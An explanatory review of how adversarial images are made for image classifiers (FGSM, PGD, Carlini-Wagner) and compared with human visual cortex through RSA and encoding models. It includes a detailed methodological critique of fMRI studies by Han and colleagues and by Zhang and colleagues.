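# How adversarial images are represented in human visual cortex and in deep networks

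## Adversarial images and how a network is compared with a brain

An adversarial image is one made or altered by optimisation so that an artificial neural network mislabels it, usually with high confidence. People usually still see in an altered image what was there before. The networks are image classifiers. They pass the brightness values of an image's pixels through a series of layers, each made of many simple computing units, and output a score for every category, often a thousand in all. Training on labelled photographs sets the weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one unit affects another.

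Neuroscientists use the same networks as models of human vision. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) reported that networks trained to recognise objects were then unsurpassed at predicting how the higher visual areas of human and monkey brains represent natural images. Puzzlingly, these models resemble visual cortex on ordinary photographs but fail on images that people recognise easily. To find where the two differ, several groups have shown adversarial images to people in brain scanners, or to monkeys with electrodes in visual cortex, and compared the recorded activity with the activity inside a network. Judging this work requires knowing how attackers make the images and how researchers compare a brain with a network.

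### Making an adversarial image

The field's standard example is a photograph of a panda, which the network GoogLeNet labelled "panda". In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern that looks like coloured static. The network's label changed to "gibbon", although a person still sees the same panda. The radiology review *Convolutional neural networks*, which reprints the picture, gives the network's confidence as 57.7% for "panda" before the change and 99.3% for "gibbon" after it. The pattern changed each pixel value by .007 on the network's input scale, which Goodfellow and colleagues equate with the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store.

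An attacker needs some limit, since otherwise they could swap the panda for a photograph of a gibbon. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and most often it caps the change to any single pixel value. On a scale of 255 brightness levels, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the usual caps as 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand categories. Other budgets limit the total squared change over the whole image, so the attacker may alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

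Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such small changes matter because their effects can add up across many pixel values. Consider one unit that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose, for illustration, that every weight has a size of 0.01, some positive and some negative, and that an attacker may change each value by 0.007. If the attacker raises every value with a positive weight and lowers every value with a negative one, each change increases the sum, which rises by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. If the attacker instead chooses at random whether to raise or lower each value, the effects mostly cancel and the sum typically moves by about 0.03, nearly 400 times less. Deep networks are not linear like this unit, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same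 method to work.

In a deep network, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss in place of the single unit's weights. The loss measures how wrong the network's output is for a given label, and its gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel would raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes this gradient once and shifts every pixel by the full ε in that direction. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the method's designers built it for speed rather than to find the smallest perturbation that works. Repeating it in small steps gives a stronger attack.

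The repeated version is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test. Its update rule is

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) ]

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, L the loss, ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the pixels, α the step size, and Π the operation that brings the image back inside the budget. The attacker proceeds as follows.

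1. Start from the original photograph plus a random perturbation that lies within the budget.
2. Run the image through the network and compute the gradient of the loss for every pixel.
3. Keep only the sign of each gradient value, and move each pixel by α in that direction.
4. Wherever a pixel has strayed more than ε from its original value, set it back to the edge of the allowed range.
5. Repeat from the second step, either for a fixed number of rounds or until the label changes.

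For example, suppose a pixel has an original brightness of 100, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. A random start puts the pixel at 103. If the gradient stays positive, the pixel goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which is clipped to 108 to stay within the budget. It stays at 108 unless the sign of its gradient flips. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong label, such as "gibbon". It replaces y with that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, so that the loss for "gibbon" falls. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label.

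PGD could get stuck at a poor solution. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses for each image were nearly equal. The perturbations were very different from one another, close to perpendicular when treated as vectors. So a network typically has many distinct adversarial perturbations for a single photograph, and an experimenter who shows people one adversarial version has sampled only one of them.

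### White-box, query and transfer attacks

An attacker needs the network's weights to compute a gradient, and an attack that uses them is called a white-box attack. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, argues that assuming the attacker knows this much is justified because it tests a system against the worst case.

Black-box attacks do not require the target network's weights, and they come in two forms. In a query attack, the attacker submits images to the target and uses its outputs to guide the attack. If the target returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how the scores change with the input. If it returns only a label, the attacker can still take a random walk along the boundary between labels. NIST reports that recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker uses a white-box attack on a different network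 to create an image, then tries that image on the target. This works because networks with different designs and training data often fail on the same images.

Adversarial images are usually less effective against a network other than the one they were optimised for. One of the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack got 46% of CIFAR-10 images right under their strongest white-box attacks, which use the network's own weights, and 64% under transfer attacks. This matters for any comparison with people, because nobody has the weights of a human visual system to use in a white-box attack. When an experimenter optimises an image against a network and shows it to a volunteer, the network faces an attack designed for it, while the volunteer faces a transfer attack. That difference alone could explain some of the apparent human advantage.

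Random noise belongs in none of these classes. It is not optimised against any network, and as the coin-flipping example shows, its effects on a unit tend to cancel, though enough of it will still make a network err, and eventually a person. Under NIST's definitions it is not a black-box attack, because the attacker uses neither the target's outputs nor a substitute network. *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks* (Han, Yoon and colleagues, 2019), an fMRI study, does call Gaussian noise a black-box attack, on the grounds that noise independent of any architecture qualifies once it causes a misclassification. Random noise is better treated as a control. If an adversarial image and a random-noise image with equally large pixel changes produce different brain activity, the structure of the adversarial pattern has had some effect beyond that of a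 disturbance alone. If they produce the same activity, the brain may only be responding to a degraded picture.

### Adversarial training

The most widely used defence feeds the attack back into training. At every step the developer attacks the current version of the network, for instance with PGD, and then adjusts the weights so that the altered photographs get their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

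min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Inside the brackets, the attacker picks the most harmful perturbation δ that the budget allows, and outside them, the developer picks the weights that keep the average loss low despite that perturbation. Random noise cannot replace adversarial perturbations in training either. A handwritten-digit classifier tested by Goodfellow and colleagues mislabelled 89.4% of adversarial images. It still mislabelled 86.2% after training with random noise of the same size added to each pixel, but only 17.9% after adversarial training.

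Networks trained this way are called robust, though they are robust only in comparison with ordinary networks. Among the 186 such networks that Bunzel surveyed, the best on CIFAR-10 labels 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under attack at 8/255. Robust networks are also less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same or similar design, by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points depending on the dataset and the type of budget. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examined four strong robust networks. On ImageNet, they label between 71.0% and 79.7% of clean photographs correctly, and between 42.2% and 62.3% under attack at 4/255.

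Resistance to small perturbations also does not mean that a network sorts images as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated images on which pairs of these four networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. They then tested the images on 17 other robust networks that had not been used to generate them. Those networks matched a person's choice 67.3% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Two people agreed 81.3% of the time.

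### The ventral visual stream and what fMRI measures

Object recognition in the primate brain depends on the ventral visual stream, a series of cortical areas that runs from the primary visual area (V1) through V2 and V4 to inferior temporal cortex (IT). A neuron in V1 responds to an edge of a certain orientation in one small part of the visual field. Some neurons in V4 respond to the curvature of an object's outline, and later areas combine information from larger parts of the visual field and respond to more complex shapes, as *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* describes. By the end of the stream, the activity distinguishes one object from another and changes little with the object's position, size, pose or background, according to *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*. The process is quick, and humans and macaques accurately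 recognise objects in images that appear for less than a tenth of a second.

A deep network also processes an image in stages, and its layers correspond loosely to the stages of visual cortex. In the networks that Storrs and colleagues tested, the layers most similar to human IT were about half to three quarters of the way from input to output. The similarity dropped sharply towards the final layers, probably because training forces those layers to output a single category name and discard information about how alike two images are.

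Most evidence about the human ventral stream comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen. Active neurons use more oxygen, but they also release substances that widen nearby vessels, and the extra blood usually brings more oxygen than the cells consume. Blood oxygen therefore rises where neurons have been active, as *Uses, misuses, new uses and fundamental limitations of magnetic resonance imaging* explains. The signal is slow, peaking about four to five seconds after the neural event, and researchers typically record it in blocks of tissue several millimetres across, called voxels, according to the clinical review *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* notes that a voxel's signal mainly reflects the input its neurons receive and, to a lesser extent, the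 impulses they send on.

Voxels in IT cannot sensibly be matched one to one with units in a network layer, even when both are recorded for the same photographs. An experimenter might have a few hundred voxels and several thousand units, measured on different scales, with no anatomical basis for pairing them. Each voxel pools a huge number of neurons that respond to different features, while each unit computes a single quantity. Voxels do not even match from one person to the next, since the fine-grained pattern of activity differs between brains. Researchers mainly get around this either by comparing which images each system represents as similar, which does not require matching voxels to units, or by using the data to learn a mapping from units to voxels.

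### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses the first approach. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) divides RSA into three steps.

The experimenter first measures the pattern of activity that each photograph evokes across the voxels of a brain area, then computes how different the patterns are for every pair of photographs. A common measure is one minus the correlation between the two patterns. It is 0 when the same voxels are relatively active for both photographs, 1 when the patterns are unrelated, and up to 2 when they are opposite. The results fill a table with one row and one column per photograph, called the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). For n photographs, the table covers n(n − 1)/2 different pairs, so the 62 images that Storrs and colleagues used give 1,891.

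The experimenter then repeats the calculation for the network, using the units of one layer in place of the voxels. The two tables have the same shape regardless of the number of voxels and units, so the experimenter can correlate them. Finally, statistical tests assess whether one layer or network predicts the brain's table better than another.

Four images, A, B, C and D, are enough to show how the correlation works. They form six pairs, listed here from most to least similar in system 1.

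| Pair | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| CD | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| BC | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| AD | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| AC | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| BD | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Many studies use a rank correlation called Kendall's tau-A, which ignores the sizes of the numbers and looks only at their order. Take any two rows, such as AB and BC. System 1 puts A and B closer together than B and C, and so does system 2, so this comparison counts as an agreement. For AB and CD the systems disagree: A and B are the closest pair in system 1, C and D in system 2. Six rows allow 15 such comparisons. The systems disagree on that one and on the three comparisons among AD, AC and BD, and they agree on the other 11. Tau-A is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the total:

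(11 − 4) / 15 = 7/15 ≈ 0.47

A value of 1 means the same order throughout, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no relation. Schütt and colleagues note that related measures, including the standard Spearman correlation, favour tables with tied values, which is one reason to choose tau-A.

The same four images can illustrate how an adversarial attack could change the score. Suppose system 1 is a late layer of a network, system 2 is human IT, and an attack on image A moves its representation in the network very close to D's. The dissimilarity for AD falls from 0.8 to 0.1. Because A is now so close to D, AC falls to 0.35 and AB rises to 0.95. If human IT still represents A as it did before, its column stays the same. Only 6 of the 15 comparisons then agree and 9 disagree, so tau-A drops from 0.47 to −0.20. A drop like this in late layers but not in early ones would indicate the stage at which the network's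 representations diverge from the brain's.

Measurement noise makes any two patterns look more different than they are, and it can do so unevenly across pairs, so Schütt and colleagues recommend distance measures that combine independent repetitions of each measurement. Averaging within voxels can also distort the measured distances. A larger problem is that two quite different systems will usually show a positive correlation, because images that resemble each other physically tend to lie close together in any representation. Schütt and colleagues therefore count a score above zero as weak support for a model, and look at whether it beats rival models and how close it comes to the best score the data allow. This caution is especially important for adversarial images, because a photograph and its adversarial version differ by only a few brightness levels, and almost any visual system that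 is not specifically vulnerable to the change will represent them similarly.

### Encoding models and the noise ceiling

An encoding model takes the second way and learns the translation. The experimenter feeds each photograph to a network, reads out the activity of one layer, and fits a weighted sum of those activities to the measured response of each voxel or neuron:

response of voxel v ≈ w₁ · (unit 1) + w₂ · (unit 2) + w₃ · (unit 3) + …

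Each voxel gets its own set of weights. A layer may have more units than there are photographs in the experiment, so the fit normally includes a penalty on large weights. Without it, the model could fit the noise in the data perfectly and fail to predict new responses. Researchers then test the model by predicting responses to photographs that were not used in the fitting. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, interpret the linear step as a stand-in for the measurement, since a voxel roughly averages over many neurons and an electrode samples a few.

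The two methods differ mainly in how much freedom they give the network. Plain RSA takes a layer as it is, with every unit counting equally. An encoding model can give units different weights, ignore some and combine others, so it often finds a good match where RSA finds a poor one. Storrs and colleagues measured the effect of this freedom with a version of RSA that reweights a layer's features. In nine networks, reweighting to fit human IT improved the match by 124%, while training the networks to recognise objects, rather than leaving their weights random, improved it by 57%. They conclude that the networks learn features that matter to IT, but not in the same proportions as IT. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn that many different sets of features can yield exactly the same predictions, so a successful encoding model does not prove that the brain uses the features in it.

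They add that a model's success supports claims only about the population of images from which its test images came. An encoding model that predicts responses to new photographs can be trusted on photographs. Adversarial images come from a different population, constructed to make the model's underlying network fail, so good performance on photographs is little evidence of how well the model will predict responses to adversarial images, which has to be measured separately.

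Whatever the method, no model can predict the random part of a measurement, so a raw score means little without the best possible score, called the noise ceiling. In RSA, experimenters use the differences between participants to estimate an upper and a lower bound on this ceiling. The upper bound is the score of the single table that correlates best with everyone's data, usually a suitably scaled average of all the participants' tables, and no model can exceed it. For the lower bound, they leave out one participant, average the others' tables, and measure how well that average predicts the omitted participant's table. A model that scores between the two bounds does as well as the data can show.

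The ceiling can be surprisingly low. Storrs and colleagues scanned 24 people over two sessions each, and the squared correlation at the ceiling was still only .16, or a correlation of about 0.4. A network with a correlation of 0.3 in such data would account for more than half of the variance that any model could explain, even though 0.3 looks low. A smaller experiment with fewer repetitions has an even lower ceiling, and its results may not distinguish a good model from a mediocre one.

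In their data, all nine networks, once trained and fitted, matched human IT about equally well, and five had at least one layer that was statistically indistinguishable from the lower bound of the ceiling. One of the nine was GoogLeNet, the type of network that misclassified the panda as a gibbon. So a design can do well on the usual test of brain similarity and still misclassify an image because of a perturbation that people cannot see.

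People and networks receive the same pixels but report different things, and their representations could diverge at several points between the pixels and the report. The perturbation may be too faint to alter activity even in V1, in which case the human brain would treat the adversarial panda as the plain panda from the start. V1 may respond to the perturbation and later areas may discard it, so that brain and network agree at early stages and differ at late ones. The perturbation may also alter activity in IT without changing what a person reports. Finally, the human report may shift, but by too little to show when viewing time is unlimited. Comparing cortical areas with network layers one at a time could in principle distinguish these cases, if the measurements are sensitive enough to detect the effect of a change of a few brightness levels.

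## The fMRI experiment with white-box attacks and random noise

Han and colleagues, engineers at the South Korean university KAIST and at Hyundai Motor, scanned 14 people while they looked at four versions of photographs. One was clean, two carried perturbations from white-box attacks, and one carried random noise as a control. The researchers gave the same images to the network they had attacked. Participants also judged the pictures during the scans, so the researchers could check whether brain activity and judgement changed together.

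### The pictures and the attacks

The 48 colour pictures showed 12 human faces, 12 animal faces, 12 natural objects and 12 artificial ones. They came from a set of 96 that earlier studies had used to compare human and monkey IT. Han and colleagues left out the pictures of bodies to save scanning time. The network was VGG19, trained on ImageNet. It has 16 convolutional layers, in which each unit responds to a small patch of the previous layer, followed by three fully connected layers, in which each unit takes input from the whole previous layer. The last of these, fc3, outputs the category scores.

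The first attack was PGD with "gibbon" as its target. It limited brightness changes to 48 levels out of 255 and took up to 20 steps of one level each, stopping early if VGG19 labeled the image "gibbon".

The second was the Carlini-Wagner attack, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It works on the logits, the raw scores that a network computes before it converts them to probabilities. For a target label t, the loss is

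f(x′) = max( [max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ] − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

where Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of label i for the altered image x′, and κ is a margin that the attacker chooses. Suppose "teapot" has the highest logit, 9, and "gibbon" has 4. The loss is then 5. It falls as the attacker changes the image, and reaches 0 when the two labels tie. With κ at 0 the loss can fall no further, while with κ at 10 it keeps falling until "gibbon" leads by 10. The original attack minimises this loss and the size of the perturbation together, so it looks for the smallest change that works. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner changed a network's label for an ImageNet photograph by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which is a single brightness level.

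Han and colleagues replaced the size term with a cap of 48 levels on the change. Their printed formula is also the untargeted form of the loss, which lowers the correct label's score until any other label overtakes it. But they state that the target was "gibbon", so either the formula contains an error or the Carlini-Wagner images ended up with a variety of wrong labels.

A budget of 48 is twelve times the usual cap for ImageNet, and people can see changes of that size. The experiment therefore cannot show how the brain responds to a perturbation as faint as the one on the panda.

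The PGD images also contain a lot of random noise. The attack starts by shifting every pixel value by a random amount between −48 and +48, which gives an average squared change of 48²/3, or 768. The 20 steps that follow can move a pixel by at most 20 levels, a squared change of 400. If the two parts are unrelated, the random start supplies about two thirds of the total squared change, and more if the attack stopped early. So comparing PGD with random noise means comparing random noise plus an adversarial component with random noise alone.

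Han and colleagues used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the random-noise images, which they call black-box. They chose that value by comparing the noise with the other perturbations by eye, but they do not give its units. On the normalised scale that networks like VGG19 usually take as input, 0.5 is about 29 brightness levels, close to the PGD images' random start. On a scale from 0 to 1, it is about 128 levels, which would obscure much of the picture.

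They also report checking that "all attacks" changed the network's top label to the target class for all 48 images. This is very hard to believe for the Gaussian noise, which was not aimed at any of the thousand possible labels. Perhaps they meant only that the noise made VGG19 misclassify the images. Even that needs confirming for each image, because their definition of a black-box attack requires misclassification.

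A better control would be the adversarial perturbation with the sign of each pixel's change flipped at random. Every pixel would still change by as much as before, but the pattern would no longer follow the network's gradient. Starting the attack from the clean photograph, with a budget of 4 or 8, would remove the other two problems.

### What the participants did

Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds at the centre of gaze. A run contained the 48 pictures from one condition in random order, along with 12 blank trials. Each participant completed eight runs, two per condition, and so saw each version of each picture twice. Participants pressed a button whenever a picture belonged to the same category as the one before it, either animate (human and animal faces) or inanimate (natural and artificial objects).

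Han and colleagues report average accuracies of 97.5% for clean images, 97.7% for PGD, 96.6% for Carlini-Wagner and 99.2% for random noise, with no significant difference between them.

The published table has an error, though. Each participant made 94 judgements per condition (47 pairs in each of two runs), so every accuracy must be a whole number of 94ths. Only four of the table's twelve columns contain such values, and two of those four are headed as other measures. The four columns average 97.5%, 97.7%, 98.3% and 97.3%. They also give the F value reported in the text, 0.23, while the four columns headed "accuracy" give about 1.6. F compares the variation between conditions with the variation within them, and chance alone produces values around 1. The last two accuracies were therefore probably 98.3% and 97.3%, and neither set of figures shows an effect.

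The test, reported as F(3, 52), treats the 56 scores as if they came from 56 different people, when 14 people gave four scores each. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, list this confusion over the unit of analysis among the errors they see most often, and recommend a mixed-effects model, which accounts for repeated measurements of the same person. Here the error mostly makes the test less sensitive, because it counts stable differences between people as noise. Average response times for the four conditions lay between 0.661 and 0.679 seconds, while individual participants' averages ranged from about 0.50 to 0.86 seconds. Removing the differences between people cuts the error variance for response times to roughly a quarter. F then rises from 0.07 to about 0.3 for response times and from 0.23 to about 0.28 for accuracy, and neither is close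 to significance. The conclusion therefore holds, although the experiment could easily have missed a slowing of less than about 40 milliseconds.

The task is a more serious limitation. A gibbon is an animal, so a human or animal face that had come to look slightly like a gibbon would still be animate, and the participant would still answer correctly. Only the 24 inanimate pictures could reveal a shift towards "gibbon", and only if the shift was large enough for a participant to mistake, say, a teapot for an animal. Even then, two such mistakes in a row would produce a correct "same" response. Accuracy was also so close to 100% that there was little room to detect a difference between conditions.

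VGG19 would also have got some answers right in this task. If it labelled every attacked picture "gibbon", it would be right about the animacy of all 24 faces. The network always fails and people almost never do, partly because the network has to choose among a thousand labels and people between only two categories.

The behavioural data do establish that people who saw visibly noisy pictures for 300 milliseconds could still tell animate from inanimate, at a perturbation size that made VGG19 classify objects as gibbons. The participants faced only a transfer attack, as people always do when an image is optimised against a network.

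To detect a smaller shift, the experimenter would need to ask about the target itself, such as whether the picture looks more like a gibbon or some other animal, or collect similarity judgements. Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013), in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, found that people tend to judge objects as similar when the objects evoke similar patterns in IT, and that IT predicts these judgements better than early visual cortex does. If an attack made a face more gibbon-like, similarity judgements might reveal it, and the experimenter could compare them directly with the brain's RDM.

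### Where the network's representations changed

For each condition, Han and colleagues built an RDM for each of eight groups of VGG19's layers, using all 1,128 pairs of the 48 pictures. Under both white-box attacks, the convolutional layers kept much of the similarity structure they had for clean images, but the fully connected layers lost it. Random noise affected all the layers, but it disrupted the fully connected layers less than the attacks did, and their RDMs for noisy and clean images remained moderately similar.

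The first result is the most secure finding in the paper. It is also expected, because the attack aims every picture at the label "gibbon". If the attack succeeds, it should push all 48 patterns in the last layers towards the pattern that a gibbon evokes, leaving little of the usual grouping of faces with faces and objects with objects. Measurement noise cannot explain the change, because a network gives exactly the same response each time it receives the same image.

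Gaussian noise disturbed the convolutional layers, which respond to local contrast and texture, more than the white-box attacks did. This could mean that the noise was simply the larger perturbation, even though the two were matched by eye. If so, a difference between the brain's responses to white-box and noisy images might reflect the strength of the perturbation rather than its structure.

### What the scans showed

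Han and colleagues used standard anatomical maps to divide visual cortex into six regions. One of them, the fusiform gyrus on the underside of the temporal lobe, is a high-level area that contains patches specialised for faces. They computed each region's RDMs from its activity six seconds after each picture appeared, then used tau-A to compare these RDMs with one another and with the network's.

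In their main comparison, they tested whether each region's RDM in each condition correlated with the network's RDM for clean images, averaged over all eight groups of layers.

| Region | Clean | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | no | yes | yes | no |
| V2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| V3/V4, dorsal part | no | yes | no | no |
| V3/V4, ventral part | no | yes | no | no |
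| Lateral occipital cortex | no | yes | no | no |
| Fusiform gyrus | no | yes | yes | no |

"Yes" marks a significant positive correlation. All nine came from white-box images, and neither clean nor randomly noisy images produced any.

Han and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the brain represents adversarial noise differently from random noise, although the difference does not affect awareness or behaviour. They cite earlier evidence that brain patterns and judgements can differ. For example, people's similarity judgements separate humans from other animals, while patterns in IT do not. They propose that participants may have been unaffected because humans have "a correction mechanism located higher in the visual pathway", which counters the adversarial effect and which VGG19 lacks. They suggest that future work should look at higher areas such as IT.

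### Testing the proposed correction

If early visual cortex registers the adversarial pattern and a later stage removes it, the effect should be present in V1 and V2 and fade in later regions. Instead, the PGD effect appears in every region scanned, and the Carlini-Wagner effect appears in V1, V2 and the fusiform gyrus but in none of the regions between them. Taken at face value, these results count against a correction within the scanned regions, though one could still take place beyond the fusiform gyrus, where the experiment has no measurements.

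I also doubt that the correlations measure an adversarial effect. They compare each brain region's RDM for the attacked images with VGG19's RDM for the clean images. A match means that the region groups the attacked images much as VGG19 groups the clean ones, which is what one would expect if the attack had not affected the brain. If cortex responded to the adversarial pattern as the network does, its RDM for the attacked images should resemble the network's RDM for those same images, including in the late layers, which the attack disrupts. The informative test is whether, at each layer, the brain's RDM for PGD images fits the network's RDM for PGD images better than the network's RDM for clean images.

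The strangest entries in the table are for the clean images, where we would most expect a match. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, used the full set of 96 pictures that Han's group drew from, with an older eight-layer network and the same tau-A measure. The network's best layer correlated at 0.24 with human IT, where the noise ceiling ran from 0.26 to 0.48. The best correlations were 0.17 in early visual cortex and 0.12 in the fusiform face area, part of the fusiform gyrus, and all three correlations were highly significant.

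The experiment found no match for clean images in any brain region, but one probably exists and went undetected. Each image was shown only twice, and Han and colleagues mention the low signal-to-noise ratio of their scans. Averaging the network's layers into one reference may also have hidden a match, because it blends early layers that respond to texture with late ones that respond to category. When the group instead used the brain's clean RDM as the reference and tested each layer separately, the clean version of fc3 correlated with it significantly. So the missing match for clean images depends partly on how they set up the analysis.

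Clean images may match the network less well than white-box images do, but nobody has tested that difference. Makin and Orban de Xivry warn against concluding that two conditions differ because one reaches significance and the other does not. They give the example of two groups of 20 with almost the same correlation, which is significant in only one group. A correlation just above the threshold for PGD images and just below it for clean images would produce the same pattern of significant and nonsignificant results.

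The group's software can run the missing test. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes how it computes the difference between two correlations in each participant and tests whether the differences are consistently above or below zero. Nili and colleagues add that such comparisons should not be formally interpreted when the RDMs contain different amounts of noise. That warning applies here because each condition had its own runs. A participant who was more alert or moved less during the PGD runs would produce cleaner PGD data, and cleaner data correlate better with any reasonable model of vision.

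The nine significant results do not amount to nine separate pieces of evidence. With 24 tests at the 5% level, about one should pass by chance, and the group describe no correction for this. More importantly, the regions are not independent. *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* reports that RDMs from different areas resemble each other more within one participant than across participants, which may be because the areas share noise. One favourable pair of runs could therefore improve the results in all six regions together, and PGD's significant results in all six look like an example of this. Comparing one person's V1 with another person's fusiform gyrus avoids the problem, since noise in one brain is unrelated to noise in another.

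### Conditions that never met in the same run

Separate runs also undermine Han and colleagues' other comparison, between the brain's RDM for clean pictures and its RDMs for the three altered versions. The correlations were small and negative, and they concluded that the brain represents clean images differently from all the others. But all four versions show the same 48 pictures, and participants recognised them almost perfectly, so brain responses to different faces should have resembled each other in every condition. If the scans had captured that grouping, the correlations would have been positive.

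Pure measurement noise would scatter the correlations around zero. A reliably negative correlation needs a systematic cause, and it is hard to think of a neural one. The test is also puzzling, because the group describe it as one-sided, and a negative correlation cannot pass the toolbox's one-sided test, which checks for correlations above zero.

Timing is one possible confound. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure?*, show that patterns from the same run are more alike the closer together in time they occur, whatever the participant was looking at. They imposed the event sequence of a decision-making task on scans of people at rest, and found structured similarities between "conditions" that had never taken place. When they ran a standard analysis on random numbers, the resulting similarity table accounted for about 84% of the variance in the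 table from real brain data. This figure does not carry over to experiments with a random order of events, because the task's constrained order makes the problem worse.

Han and colleagues report showing a new picture every 2 seconds, though the run length they give fits 4 seconds better. At either pace, the blood-oxygen response is so slow that a scan taken six seconds after one picture also contains responses to its neighbours. They do not specify whether the order of pictures differed between participants. If it did, this overlap would mostly add noise and make real effects harder to find, but if everyone saw the same order in a given condition, it would produce the same false pattern in all 14 participants' data.

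The group could check for this without scanning anyone again. Everyone saw the clean pictures in two separate runs, so the RDM from the first clean run should correlate with the RDM from the second. If that correlation is also near zero, the scans did not capture a stable arrangement of the pictures, and the comparison between clean and altered versions is meaningless. If it is clearly positive while the correlations between conditions stay negative, those negative correlations would need an explanation.

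A new experiment should mix all four versions within every run, so that alertness, movement and scanner drift affect them equally. Cai and colleagues describe computing distances between patterns from different runs, which removes part of the bias from timing, and propose a statistical model that reduces it further. Showing 24 pictures four times each, instead of 48 twice, would take no longer in the scanner and give more reliable patterns for each picture.

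Mixing the versions would also make it possible to measure the distance between a clean picture and its own attacked version, which is what the correction hypothesis is about. None of Han's RDMs contains this distance, because each covers a single condition. If early cortex registers the adversarial pattern and later areas cancel it, the attacked version should lie further from the clean one in V1 than an equally strong random-noise version does, and this excess should shrink towards the fusiform gyrus. Showing that the cancellation also happens later in time would need a faster measure than fMRI. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* combines fMRI with EEG, which records electrical activity at the scalp millisecond by millisecond. It also tests differences between conditions directly and gives a noise ceiling for every region, so a reader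 can tell whether an effect is absent or the scan was too insensitive to detect it.

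## The fMRI experiment with fooling images and interference images

A second group, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021), scanned people with two kinds of adversarial image. A fooling image looks meaningless to people, but a network confidently labels it as, say, a banana. An interference image is a photograph of a banana with a little noise added, which people still recognize but the network mislabels. People therefore group the interference image with the original photograph, while the network groups the fooling image with it. The study, *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether activity in visual cortex follows what a person sees and whether activity inside a network follows the label it gives.

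The group had already described the work in a conference paper, *Representation of adversarial images in deep neural networks and the human brain* (2018), and a preprint, *Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images in deep neural networks* (2018). The three versions differ in ways that affect how the results can be interpreted.

### Making the two kinds of image

The network was AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. Zhang and colleagues chose 40 photographs from 40 categories, eight each of dogs, birds, cars, fruit and aquatic animals. AlexNet labelled every photograph correctly with a probability above 0.99. They made one fooling image and one interference image for each photograph, which gave 120 images including the originals.

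For the fooling images they followed a method that Anh Nguyen and colleagues published in 2015, and searched for the image I that maximises

P_c(I) − λ‖I − I_mean‖²

P_c(I) is the probability that AlexNet assigns to category c, the label of the matching photograph. I_mean is the average of all ImageNet images, and the second term is the total squared difference from that average. The constant λ sets the weight of this term, which keeps the pixel values from becoming extreme. The search starts from the average image and repeatedly follows the gradient of this quantity with respect to the pixels until their values settle. AlexNet gave every finished fooling image the intended label with a probability above 0.99.

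This white-box method uses the photograph's label but none of its pixels, so there is no reason to expect a fooling "banana" to share the layout or colours of the banana photograph. These images look like noise to people, although *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) reports that people can guess a network's label for such images better than chance.

Zhang and colleagues made the interference images with a cruder procedure. They picked a wrong label for each photograph, such as "bird" for a dog, and changed the brightness of every pixel by a random amount between −5 and +5 levels. They kept the new image only if the probability of "bird" went up, and repeated the process until that probability passed 0.5. This is a query attack, and so a true black-box attack, unlike Han's random noise.

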